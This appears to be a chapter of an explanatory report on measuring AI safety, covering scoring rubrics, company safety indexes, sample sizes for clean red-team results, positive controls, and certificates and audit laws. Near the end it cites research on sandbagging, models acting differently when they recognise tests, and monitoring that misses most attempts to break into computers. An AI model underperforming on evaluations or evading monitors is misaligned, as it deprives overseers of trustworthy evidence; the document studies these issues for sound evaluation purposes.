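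A minimum rule prevents this by failing the whole review if one critical item scores below a set mark, whatever the total. With a minimum of 60 for doses, the assistant fails. The suicide study uses a similar rule within each dimension, rating the chatbot by the worst thing it did. *PatientAgentBench* similarly gives its lowest score for missing an emergency. *SciHazard* applies the idea to harmful instructions. An answer that lacks an essential step gets a low rating for how far someone could carry out the plan, however detailed the rest is.

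Under minimum rules, each added critical item makes it more likely that an acceptable system will fail. Suppose a review has ten critical items and each one wrongly fails an acceptable system 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, an acceptable system has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of failing at least one item, so a fail is fairly weak evidence that a system is unacceptable. It is better to have two or three critical items and measure them well. Reviewers can retest a system that narrowly fails, but they should use new questions and count both results so that a supplier can't keep retaking the test until its system passes.

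Some averages go wrong because they combine scales that point in different directions. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best mark on all eight of their scales, but later treat a high mark on the two harm scales as a sign of more harm. If the later description is right, a psychiatrist who worried more about harm would have raised the overall average.

Even a sensible total doesn't show a buyer where a system fails. Li, Huang and colleagues picked out three models that gave unsafe answers at nearly the same overall rate, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but whose rates on questions about radiological and nuclear hazards ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. One of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the worst on suicide and self-harm but the best on weapons and explosives combined. A school and a chemicals company would therefore have good reasons to choose different models.

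### Numbers that are only labels

Reviewers often choose between words such as "poor", "adequate" and "good", and someone later turns the words into numbers. Suppose system X is poor on one item and good on another, while system Y is adequate on both. The winner depends on the numbers:

| Numbers for poor, adequate, good | Total for X | Total for Y | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
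| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 4 | X |
| 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | Y |

All three sets of numbers keep the order of the words, and the reviewers' judgements are the same in every row. The sets differ only in the size of the step from "poor" to "adequate" compared with the step from "adequate" to "good", which the words don't define. In a safety review, there is a case for 1, 3, 4, because the step from poor to adequate is often where people stop getting hurt, but whoever chooses the numbers should state that choice and defend it. However, if one system is at least as good as another on every item and better on at least one, it scores higher with any numbers that keep the order, as long as every item has some weight.

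Risk matrices have a similar weakness. A risk matrix is a grid that rates each hazard by how often it happens and how bad it is, usually in a few broad categories. Safety teams like them because they fit on one slide. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, suppose a hospital calls a hazard frequent if it happens more than five times a year, and severe if each case costs more than five extra days in hospital:

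| Hazard | Cases a year | Extra days per case | Extra days a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late referral | 4 | 4 | 16 | Low (neither frequent nor severe) |
| Confusing label | 6 | 1 | 6 | Medium (frequent, not severe) |

The matrix ranks the confusing label first, although patients lose almost three times as many days to late referrals. Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. That pattern is common, since organisations usually deal quickly with anything both frequent and severe. A team that already has rough numbers for both columns should multiply them rather than convert them into colours.

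The best test of whether such cases often affect real decisions comes from medicine, where researchers used to grade clinical trials on quality scales so they could give more attention to the good ones. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) used 25 different scales to grade 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery.

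On six of the scales, only the low-quality trials showed a clear advantage for the newer form of the drug. On seven others, only the high-quality trials did. On the remaining 12, high-quality and low-quality trials gave similar results. A surgeon who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same drug, depending on which published scale they used.

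One item, whether the people assessing the results knew which drug each patient had received, was more informative than the totals. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%, so the true figure could be small. Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing a trial's relevant features one by one instead of relying on a summary score. This evidence comes from a single set of 17 drug trials and may not carry over to AI reviews, but nobody has given a good reason why totals should work better for AI.

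### Two reviews of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index sorts its 37 indicators into six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave its seven experts evidence sheets with public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert then gave every company a letter grade for each of the domains that expert covered. The institute converted the letters into numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domains. The results appear here beside those from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition:

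| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, crossing a grade boundary at 2.3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 had separated fourth place from sixth in December, so those positions meant little. The fall in xAI's score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is much larger and harder to dismiss. But the index also had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military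 use, and a new panel member, and xAI had not returned the survey this time.

Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if they knew how far the experts agreed, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0 could mean that four experts all gave a C, or that two gave an A and two gave an F. Agreement among experts in other fields ranges from almost none to very good, so it is not safe to assume that this panel agrees. Confidentiality may help the experts be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the grades without the names.

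The weights are partly hidden too. Within a domain, each expert decides how much each indicator matters. The institute defends this as a way to use the experts' judgement, but concedes that it makes the grades less consistent. The six domains have equal weights, so an indicator counts for less, on average, in a domain that has more of them. Existential safety, meaning preparation for the most extreme risks from future AI, has four indicators, which count for an average of 1/24 of the total each. Information sharing has ten, which average 1/60 each.

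The average also hides a weakness that all the companies share. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, so a rule requiring at least a C in every domain would have failed all nine, including the leader, which got a C+ overall.

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, took almost the opposite approach in a December 2025 review. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at 12 companies' safety frameworks and scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can find the passage or reasoning they dispute, and a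 second team could score the same frameworks and calculate a kappa.

When Stein-Perlman announced a similar project, AI Lab Watch, in *new scorecard evaluating ai companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI partly answers this question for its own scores. Full marks stand for the practices of mature high-risk industries, and a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would get 54%. So the low scores do not come entirely from asking for things no AI company has promised.

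These scores still measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not follow its framework, and that they check whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A company could therefore outrank another that does much more for safety, because it has promised more.

How Google DeepMind compares with Meta depends heavily on what the reviewers count. On AI Lab Watch in July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, the highest of seven companies, and 13% for sharing information about risks. Meta got 0% for both. Google DeepMind also has a wide overall lead in the AI Safety Index, with 2.01 to Meta's 1.32. But the two are almost level in the index's safety frameworks domain, where Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-. For that domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own experts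 do the grading. Meta seems to do much better on its written framework than on the other things these reviewers count.

These reviews should not produce the same ranking, because one assesses whether a company's written policy resembles good practice in other industries, while another also considers test results, protection for whistleblowers and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The reviews publish enough of their evidence or reasons for a reader to see why they differ, but that doesn't help a buyer who has seen only the ranking. eWeek suggests using the index to compare how suppliers are run, not to rank their products, which seems about right.

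The details are also more useful than the rank. SaferAI's median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe such a role in detail. A buyer can ask any supplier whether it has such an executive, and who that is. The answer may well have changed since December 2025. Some of the scores probably have too, because SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

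## Working out what a clean test result shows

Even if the hospital knows that a supplier has a senior executive in charge of risk, it doesn't know how often the supplier's assistant recommends a dangerous dose. To find out, the pharmacists hold 520 test conversations, read every transcript and see no dangerous answer. But an assistant that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, ten times the pharmacists' limit, would produce the same result 95% of the time.

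### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the assistant gives a dangerous answer. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, uses these two approximations to reach the rule of three:

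*p* ≈ 3/*n*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They call it Hanley's formula, after Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to the medical literature of 1975.

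For 520 clean tests, the rule gives 0.58%, and the exact solution is 0.57%. At 200,000 conversations a year, that is about 1,150 dangerous answers, and the pharmacists' limit is two. The 1,150 is the largest number consistent with a clean result at the usual 95% standard, not the number to expect. An assistant with a higher rate of dangerous answers would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

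Bringing the upper bound down to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, which is more conversations than the hospital expects in its first year. Even if the pharmacists checked every real conversation for a year and found nothing dangerous, the upper bound would still be 1.5 in 100,000.

Demanding a completely clean result is also hard on good assistants. One with a rate of one in a million, ten times better than it needs to be, has about a one in four chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 300,000 tests. The pharmacists can allow for this by running more tests and tolerating a failure or two:

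| Dangerous answers allowed | Tests needed for an upper bound of one in 100,000 | Chance that an assistant with a rate of one in a million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 97% |

The supplier has to choose the row before testing starts. If they could move down a row after each failure, they would get several chances to pass, and the 95% would no longer hold.

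The rule also works for groups of patients. If 40 of the 520 conversations were with patients whose kidneys work poorly, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers for that group is about 7%. With 10,000 such conversations a year, there could still be more than 700 dangerous answers to these patients despite the clean test result.

### Adding what people already know

The rule of three ignores everything except the test, so its result can look far too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from the 1983 article. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old one.

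Suppose a radiologist thought beforehand that the new agent was, on average, as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky. Winkler and colleagues calculate that after the 167 patients, this radiologist can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. The data are the same, and the difference comes from the radiologist's starting belief. That belief needs its own evidence, such as chemical similarity to the old agent, and the pharmacists should ask for it if a supplier uses this method to claim a bound much lower than 0.57%.

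An upper bound is also a poor number to put into further calculations. In an experimental screening programme, a blood test for rare metabolic disorders had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when it gave its first positive result, for Smith's daughter Casey. If her parents had used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-alarm rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the mean of Winkler and colleagues' probability distribution for that rate gave 5.3%. Assuming the worst about the test would therefore have made the disorder look less likely. The pharmacists would make the same mistake if they assumed the worst about an automated grader's false-alarm rate when deciding whether to read a flagged answer.

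### Choosing the number of tests in advance

Before paying for the testing, the hospital can work out how much a clean result would show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for this. The paper is a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and its sample sizes are correct.

The formula compares two possible systems, an acceptable one with harm rate *s* and an unacceptable one with a higher rate *u*. They get through *n* tests cleanly with probabilities (1 − *s*)ⁿ and (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result. (Kaur writes it the other way up.) To multiply the odds that a system is acceptable by a factor *K*, the tester needs

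*n* ≥ ln *K* / ln[(1 − *s*)/(1 − *u*)] ≈ ln *K* / (*u* − *s*)

The table shows Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The second row uses only the unacceptable rate, so it matches the rule of three.

| What a clean result achieves | *u* = 1 in 100 | *u* = 1 in 1,000 | *u* = 1 in 10,000 | *u* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds that the system is acceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
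| Would happen less than 5% of the time with the unacceptable system | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiplies the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiplies the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For common harms, quite small tests are enough. If the pharmacists want to know whether the assistant needlessly refuses more than one ordinary question in 100, a test of 299 questions with no needless refusals is good evidence that it doesn't. Kaur argues partly against people who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the first column supports the argument. Seven of the eight published test sets in the paper have at least 299 questions.

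The same test sets are too small to rule out rare harms. The largest has 2,100 questions, so none reaches the 2,995 in the second column. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520. A model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 times would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without giving one.

The hospital's pharmacists need many more clean tests to rule out an assistant slightly over the limit than to rule out a very dangerous one. It takes about 25,600 clean tests to shift the odds tenfold towards an assistant at the limit of one in 100,000 and away from one ten times as dangerous. If the other assistant is only twice as dangerous, the same shift takes about 230,000.

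Kaur derives the factor *K* from how bad a mistake would be. If launching an unacceptable assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the hospital should launch only when the odds that it is acceptable are at least 100 to 1. If the hospital starts from even odds, it needs a likelihood ratio of 100. If it thinks only one such product in ten is acceptable, it starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs a ratio of 900.

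If the second assistant's error rate is twice the limit, those ratios require about 460,000 and 680,000 clean tests. Much greater scepticism raises the number by only about half, because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio. A limit ten times stricter would multiply the number by ten. The pharmacists should therefore spend more time agreeing on the tolerable rate than arguing about whether a mistake is 100 or 200 times as bad as a delay.

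Comparing two products takes more test questions than checking one product against a high harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a buyer needs 3,679 questions for each system. None of Kaur's eight test sets is nearly that large, so a small difference between two suppliers' scores on them is weak evidence that one system is safer.

### How much one failure counts

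One dangerous answer usually changes the hospital's estimate more than 520 good ones do, but this depends on how rare the harm is. The next table uses Kaur's formulas for 520 tests, again with an acceptable rate half the unacceptable one. A number above 1 means the result raises the probability that the system is acceptable.

| Unacceptable rate | Clean result multiplies the odds by | Exactly one failure multiplies the odds by |
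|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.2% | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 0.51 |

When the unacceptable rate is 1%, a single failure in 520 tests is evidence of safety, because the unacceptable system would fail about five times on average. Kaur claims that a clean result at this rate carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. The figure is correct as a comparison of size (on a logarithmic scale), but both results are evidence of safety. Only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27% is a single failure evidence against safety and a clean result stronger evidence for it. Below 0.13%, the failure is the stronger evidence.

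The pharmacists are concerned with rates far below that. If they think an assistant is equally likely to be at the limit or ten times as dangerous, 520 clean tests raise the probability that it is at the limit from 50% to 51%. If one of the 520 answers is dangerous, that probability falls to about 9%, and the transcript may show which drug or kind of patient to look at next.

### Tests that repeat each other

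People who write 520 test questions rarely think of 520 separate situations. They write perhaps 52 and reword each one ten times. If the assistant handles one wording well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the later wordings provide less information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of wordings of each question, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the hospital's 520 tests equivalent to only about 274 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%, or roughly 2,200 dangerous answers a year. If all ten wordings of a question always succeeded or failed together, the pharmacists' 520 tests would be equivalent to only 52.

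Kaur treats this correction as a rule of thumb and prefers a model that lets the failure rate vary between groups of questions. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a clean test because every question has the same result. The pharmacists could estimate ρ from an earlier release that failed some questions. They could also avoid most of the problem by writing fewer versions of more questions.

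Asking the same question several times creates a similar difficulty. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had produced a harmful response. Readers could not work out how often a response was harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses. The hospital should ask for both counts, since an assistant that gives the wrong dose one time in five may look fine to someone who asks once.

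### Checking that the test can find the fault

The number of tests doesn't show whether they could catch the fault in question. The pharmacists can find out by running the tests on a system they know is faulty, which Kaur calls a positive control.

The supplier could prepare 20 copies of the assistant, each with a different planted fault, and mix them with sound copies without telling the pharmacists which is which. One faulty copy might have a medicines database that lists methotrexate for arthritis as a daily drug. Suppose the pharmacists find a fault in 90% of the faulty copies and think they have found one in 10% of the sound copies. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, because 90% of sound copies and 10% of faulty copies get a clean result. With a fixed set of questions, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to favor a harm rate of one in 2,000 over one in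 1,000 by the same ratio.

False alarms matter as much as the faults found. If the pharmacists also reported a fault in 85% of sound copies, the ratio for a clean result would be only 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. For the same reason, an "attack success rate", the share of attempts in which a tester gets a harmful response, is hard to interpret by itself. A tester who succeeds against almost every system learns little from succeeding against another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when such rates can count as measurements of safety. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models with known faults, but almost none report how often their tests catch those faults.

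Twenty copies give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the pharmacists find 18 of the 20 faults, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would reduce the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 2.8. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

Testers who improvise have to be careful about what they count as one trial. If a pharmacist asks 100 questions, each based on the previous answer, Kaur counts them as one trial because they all depend on one line of attack. A second trial needs another pharmacist who has not seen the first one's notes. Two clean trials would give a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81 if they were independent. But if neither pharmacist misspells a drug's name, both trials would miss any failure that a misspelling triggers, so they are not independent and the second adds less.

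### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) looked at software in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Critical equipment in airliners usually had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation.

They asked how far a spotless test record could support such a claim. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, the answer is simple. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours without one is

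*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. For the hospital, the formula gives an even chance that the 520 conversations after a clean test will also be clean. The chance of a whole year of 200,000 conversations without a dangerous answer is about one in 390. A year without a dangerous answer is a stricter goal than the pharmacists' limit, and few people start with no view at all. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that disputes over the starting belief will not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

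Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less as the software improves. In one military-style command and control system, testers ran the software for 6,380 units of time before the 40th failure. The average time to the next failure, estimated with a statistical model, was then 289 units. By the 130th failure they had run it for 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054. The gains shrink because testers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

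If testing alone can't support the claim, some of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if *n* earlier products have all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will do so is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86%. This figure would help the hospital only if the five products resembled the new one and somebody had checked that they met a comparable limit. The calculation treats all six as products of the same kind, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

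A second safeguard looks more promising. Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous dose in one conversation in 1,000, and a separate program that checks doses against a table misses one dangerous dose in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed dangerous dose in 100,000 conversations. The pharmacists could support the first rate with about 3,000 clean conversations and the second with about 300 dangerous doses that the program blocks, so they seem to have avoided nearly all of the 300,000 tests.

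The multiplication works only if the two safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs made failures rarer, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A misspelt drug name, for example, might confuse both the assistant and the checking program. If the program misses one in ten of the dangerous doses that the assistant actually proposes, the combined rate is one in 10,000, ten times the limit. To measure the program's miss rate directly, the pharmacists would need about 300 of the assistant's real mistakes. At one mistake per 1,000 conversations, collecting them would take about 300,000 conversations. The second safeguard is still worth having, but adding it does not prove that the assistant meets the limit.

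### What more tests cannot fix

The number of tests is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993 because faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They also reject a view that other writers had attributed to them, that testing can never support a claimed failure probability below some fixed figure such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

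The hospital could have language models play 300,000 patients. At two minutes per transcript, the pharmacists would need 10,000 hours to read the results, so they would have to use an automated grader. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five at random, they need 375,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. If it also wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, they have to read about 375 flagged transcripts, which is manageable. A grader that always misses one kind of mistake, such as a dose that is right for adults but wrong for someone with kidney disease, is a much worse problem, because no number of tests would reveal that mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports none.

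The tests also have to resemble what patients ask. If the simulated patients all have healthy kidneys, 300,000 clean conversations give no upper bound on how many dangerous answers kidney patients receive, and those answers alone could take the hospital over its limit. Kaur compared the wording of two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a standard measure, the test questions had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real queries. This is a reason not to use these test sets to predict ordinary conversations, though it doesn't make them bad tests of how a model handles attackers, whose requests differ from ordinary ones.

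Knowing what patients ask about can reduce the number of tests needed. If only one conversation in ten is about doses, and dangerous dosing answers never occur in the other nine, the assistant can give a dangerous answer in one dosing conversation in 10,000 and still meet the overall limit. Showing that takes about 30,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. The smaller number is enough only if the other conversations never contain dangerous dosing answers, so the pharmacists should sample those conversations too. For example, the assistant might tell a patient who asked only about side effects to take an extra tablet.

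Some tests measure a substitute for the real danger because it is easier to measure. A tester who worries about weapons will not let a model help build one, so the model gets a harmless task that supposedly needs the same skills. Kaur borrows a condition for such substitutes from medicine, where a laboratory measurement can stand in for illness or death only if it predicts them in the patients concerned. A clean result on the substitute is weak evidence if the model could fail the harmless task and still help with the real one. The tester can also get a misleadingly low score by surrounding the model with the wrong software, as in Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo.

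A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur cites *AI Sandbagging* (2025), by van der Weij and colleagues, as evidence that language models can deliberately do worse on evaluations, which would hide a dangerous ability. The medicines assistant might instead take more care with test patients than with real ones. It could do this without any intention to deceive, because pharmacists' questions may look like exam questions, with the drug, dose and age neatly stated, and the model may have learned to answer those carefully.

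More tests do not help here, because they all measure how the assistant behaves when it recognises a test. A positive control may not help either. If the faulty copies do not recognise the test but the real assistant does, the pharmacists will overestimate their chance of catching a real fault.

Such doubts limit how strong the evidence from a clean result can be. Suppose the pharmacists think there is a 10% chance that an unacceptable assistant would get a clean result however many tests they ran, because it recognises the tests, the grader misses its mistakes or the test patients are the wrong ones. An unacceptable assistant then passes at least 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot exceed 10. If the hospital starts from even odds that the assistant is acceptable, even a million tests cannot raise its confidence above 91%. Reducing the doubt from 10% to 5% would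 raise the maximum ratio to 20.

The pharmacists can make the tests more like real use by taking real questions from their helpline, removing the names but leaving in the spelling mistakes, and sending them through the same website that patients will use. Once patients start using the assistant, the pharmacists can compare its behavior with the test results on something easy to count, such as how often it refers people who ask about blood thinners. If it referred 30% of them in the tests but refers only 18% of similar patients in real use, either the test questions were unrepresentative or the assistant behaves differently with patients. In either case, the clean result no longer supports the claim.

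## Deciding whether a passed review can certify safety

Besides test results, the supplier of the medicines assistant may send the hospital an ISO certificate, a European declaration of conformity, a report from an outside auditor, or all three. None of these documents has to show how often the assistant gives a dangerous answer, which is what the pharmacists need to know.

### What existing certificates cover

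ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has such a system and uses it. The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it explains why.

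A supplier could earn this certificate and still sell an assistant that recommends dangerous doses, provided it had assessed the risk, recorded a decision and planned to revisit it. Well-run companies probably make fewer dangerous products, so the certificate is still some evidence of safety. The hospital should first check that the certificate covers the team that built the assistant.

Colorado's first AI law would have let a company defend itself against the attorney general if it followed a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, but only if it had also found and fixed the violation through its own testing, reviews or user feedback. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the state repealed that law before it took effect, and the replacement contains no such defence.

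The EU AI Act comes closer to assessing the product. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping and accuracy. Article 43 sets out two main routes. Under internal control, the company checks its own quality management system and technical documents, with no outsider involved. Under the other, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, called a notified body, examines both and can run its own tests.

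Most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, go through internal control. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the company has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case it can choose internal control instead. AI inside a product that other EU safety law already covers generally goes through that product's usual procedure. Software that tells individual patients what dose to take would probably count as a medical device, and most such software needs a notified body.

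The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 9 requires someone to have judged the system's remaining risk acceptable, which looks much like a safety claim. But the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and under internal control the supplier makes the judgement. The hospital can ask the supplier for that judgement and the harm rate it was based on, and a supplier that did the work properly should have both ready.

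### What the new audit duties ask auditors to conclude

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. The main duties of the law, SB 315, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). From 1 January 2028, they must also each hire an auditor every year.

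The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which quotes the law, describes the audit as covering only the section on frameworks, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Act. On either reading, the auditor assesses what the developer did, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose framework tolerates too much risk. Because the developer writes the framework, the audit may also give it a reason to promise less.

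Illinois law has rules to keep the auditor independent. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. But the public and the state get a redacted report, and the developer chooses the redactions within legal limits. DLA Piper found no provision explicitly entitling a state body to the full version.

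At the end of November 2026, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed SB 315 among the laws due to take effect on 1 January, a year before its audits begin. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law that might replace it. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that carry out such audits.

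President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The outsider is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

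Checking whether controls operate as intended is more demanding than checking whether they exist, but it does not show whether they are adequate. Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch one in ten attempts by a model to break into other computers. If the monitoring catches one in ten, it is operating as intended, even though the other nine attempts go ahead.

The companies also have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the audits, because the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). One company's auditor could therefore work at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed, and another's at a higher one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but who checks the auditors is still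 a question worth asking.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and that their board committees will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Nobody can enforce these promises directly, but they may eventually matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that did not sign.

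### When a checklist could certify safety

Inspectors have long certified simple machines from a list of checks, and this works for some of them, such as steam boilers. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. An inspector who measures the thickness and knows the strength of the steel can therefore work out how much pressure the boiler can hold. The inspector also checks that the safety valve opens before the pressure gets that high.

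A checklist has its best claim to certify safety when four conditions hold:

- The technology is stable, so the boiler that runs next year is the one the inspector saw.
- Engineers know the ways in which it can hurt someone, largely because they have investigated earlier explosions.
- Each item acts on one of those ways, as the thickness of the wall does.
- Boilers that passed have a service record. If 30,000 of one type ran for a year without an explosion, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one explosion per 10,000 boilers a year.

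The service record is the most important condition because it shows how often boilers explode after passing inspection. The other conditions let an inspector apply that record to the next boiler.

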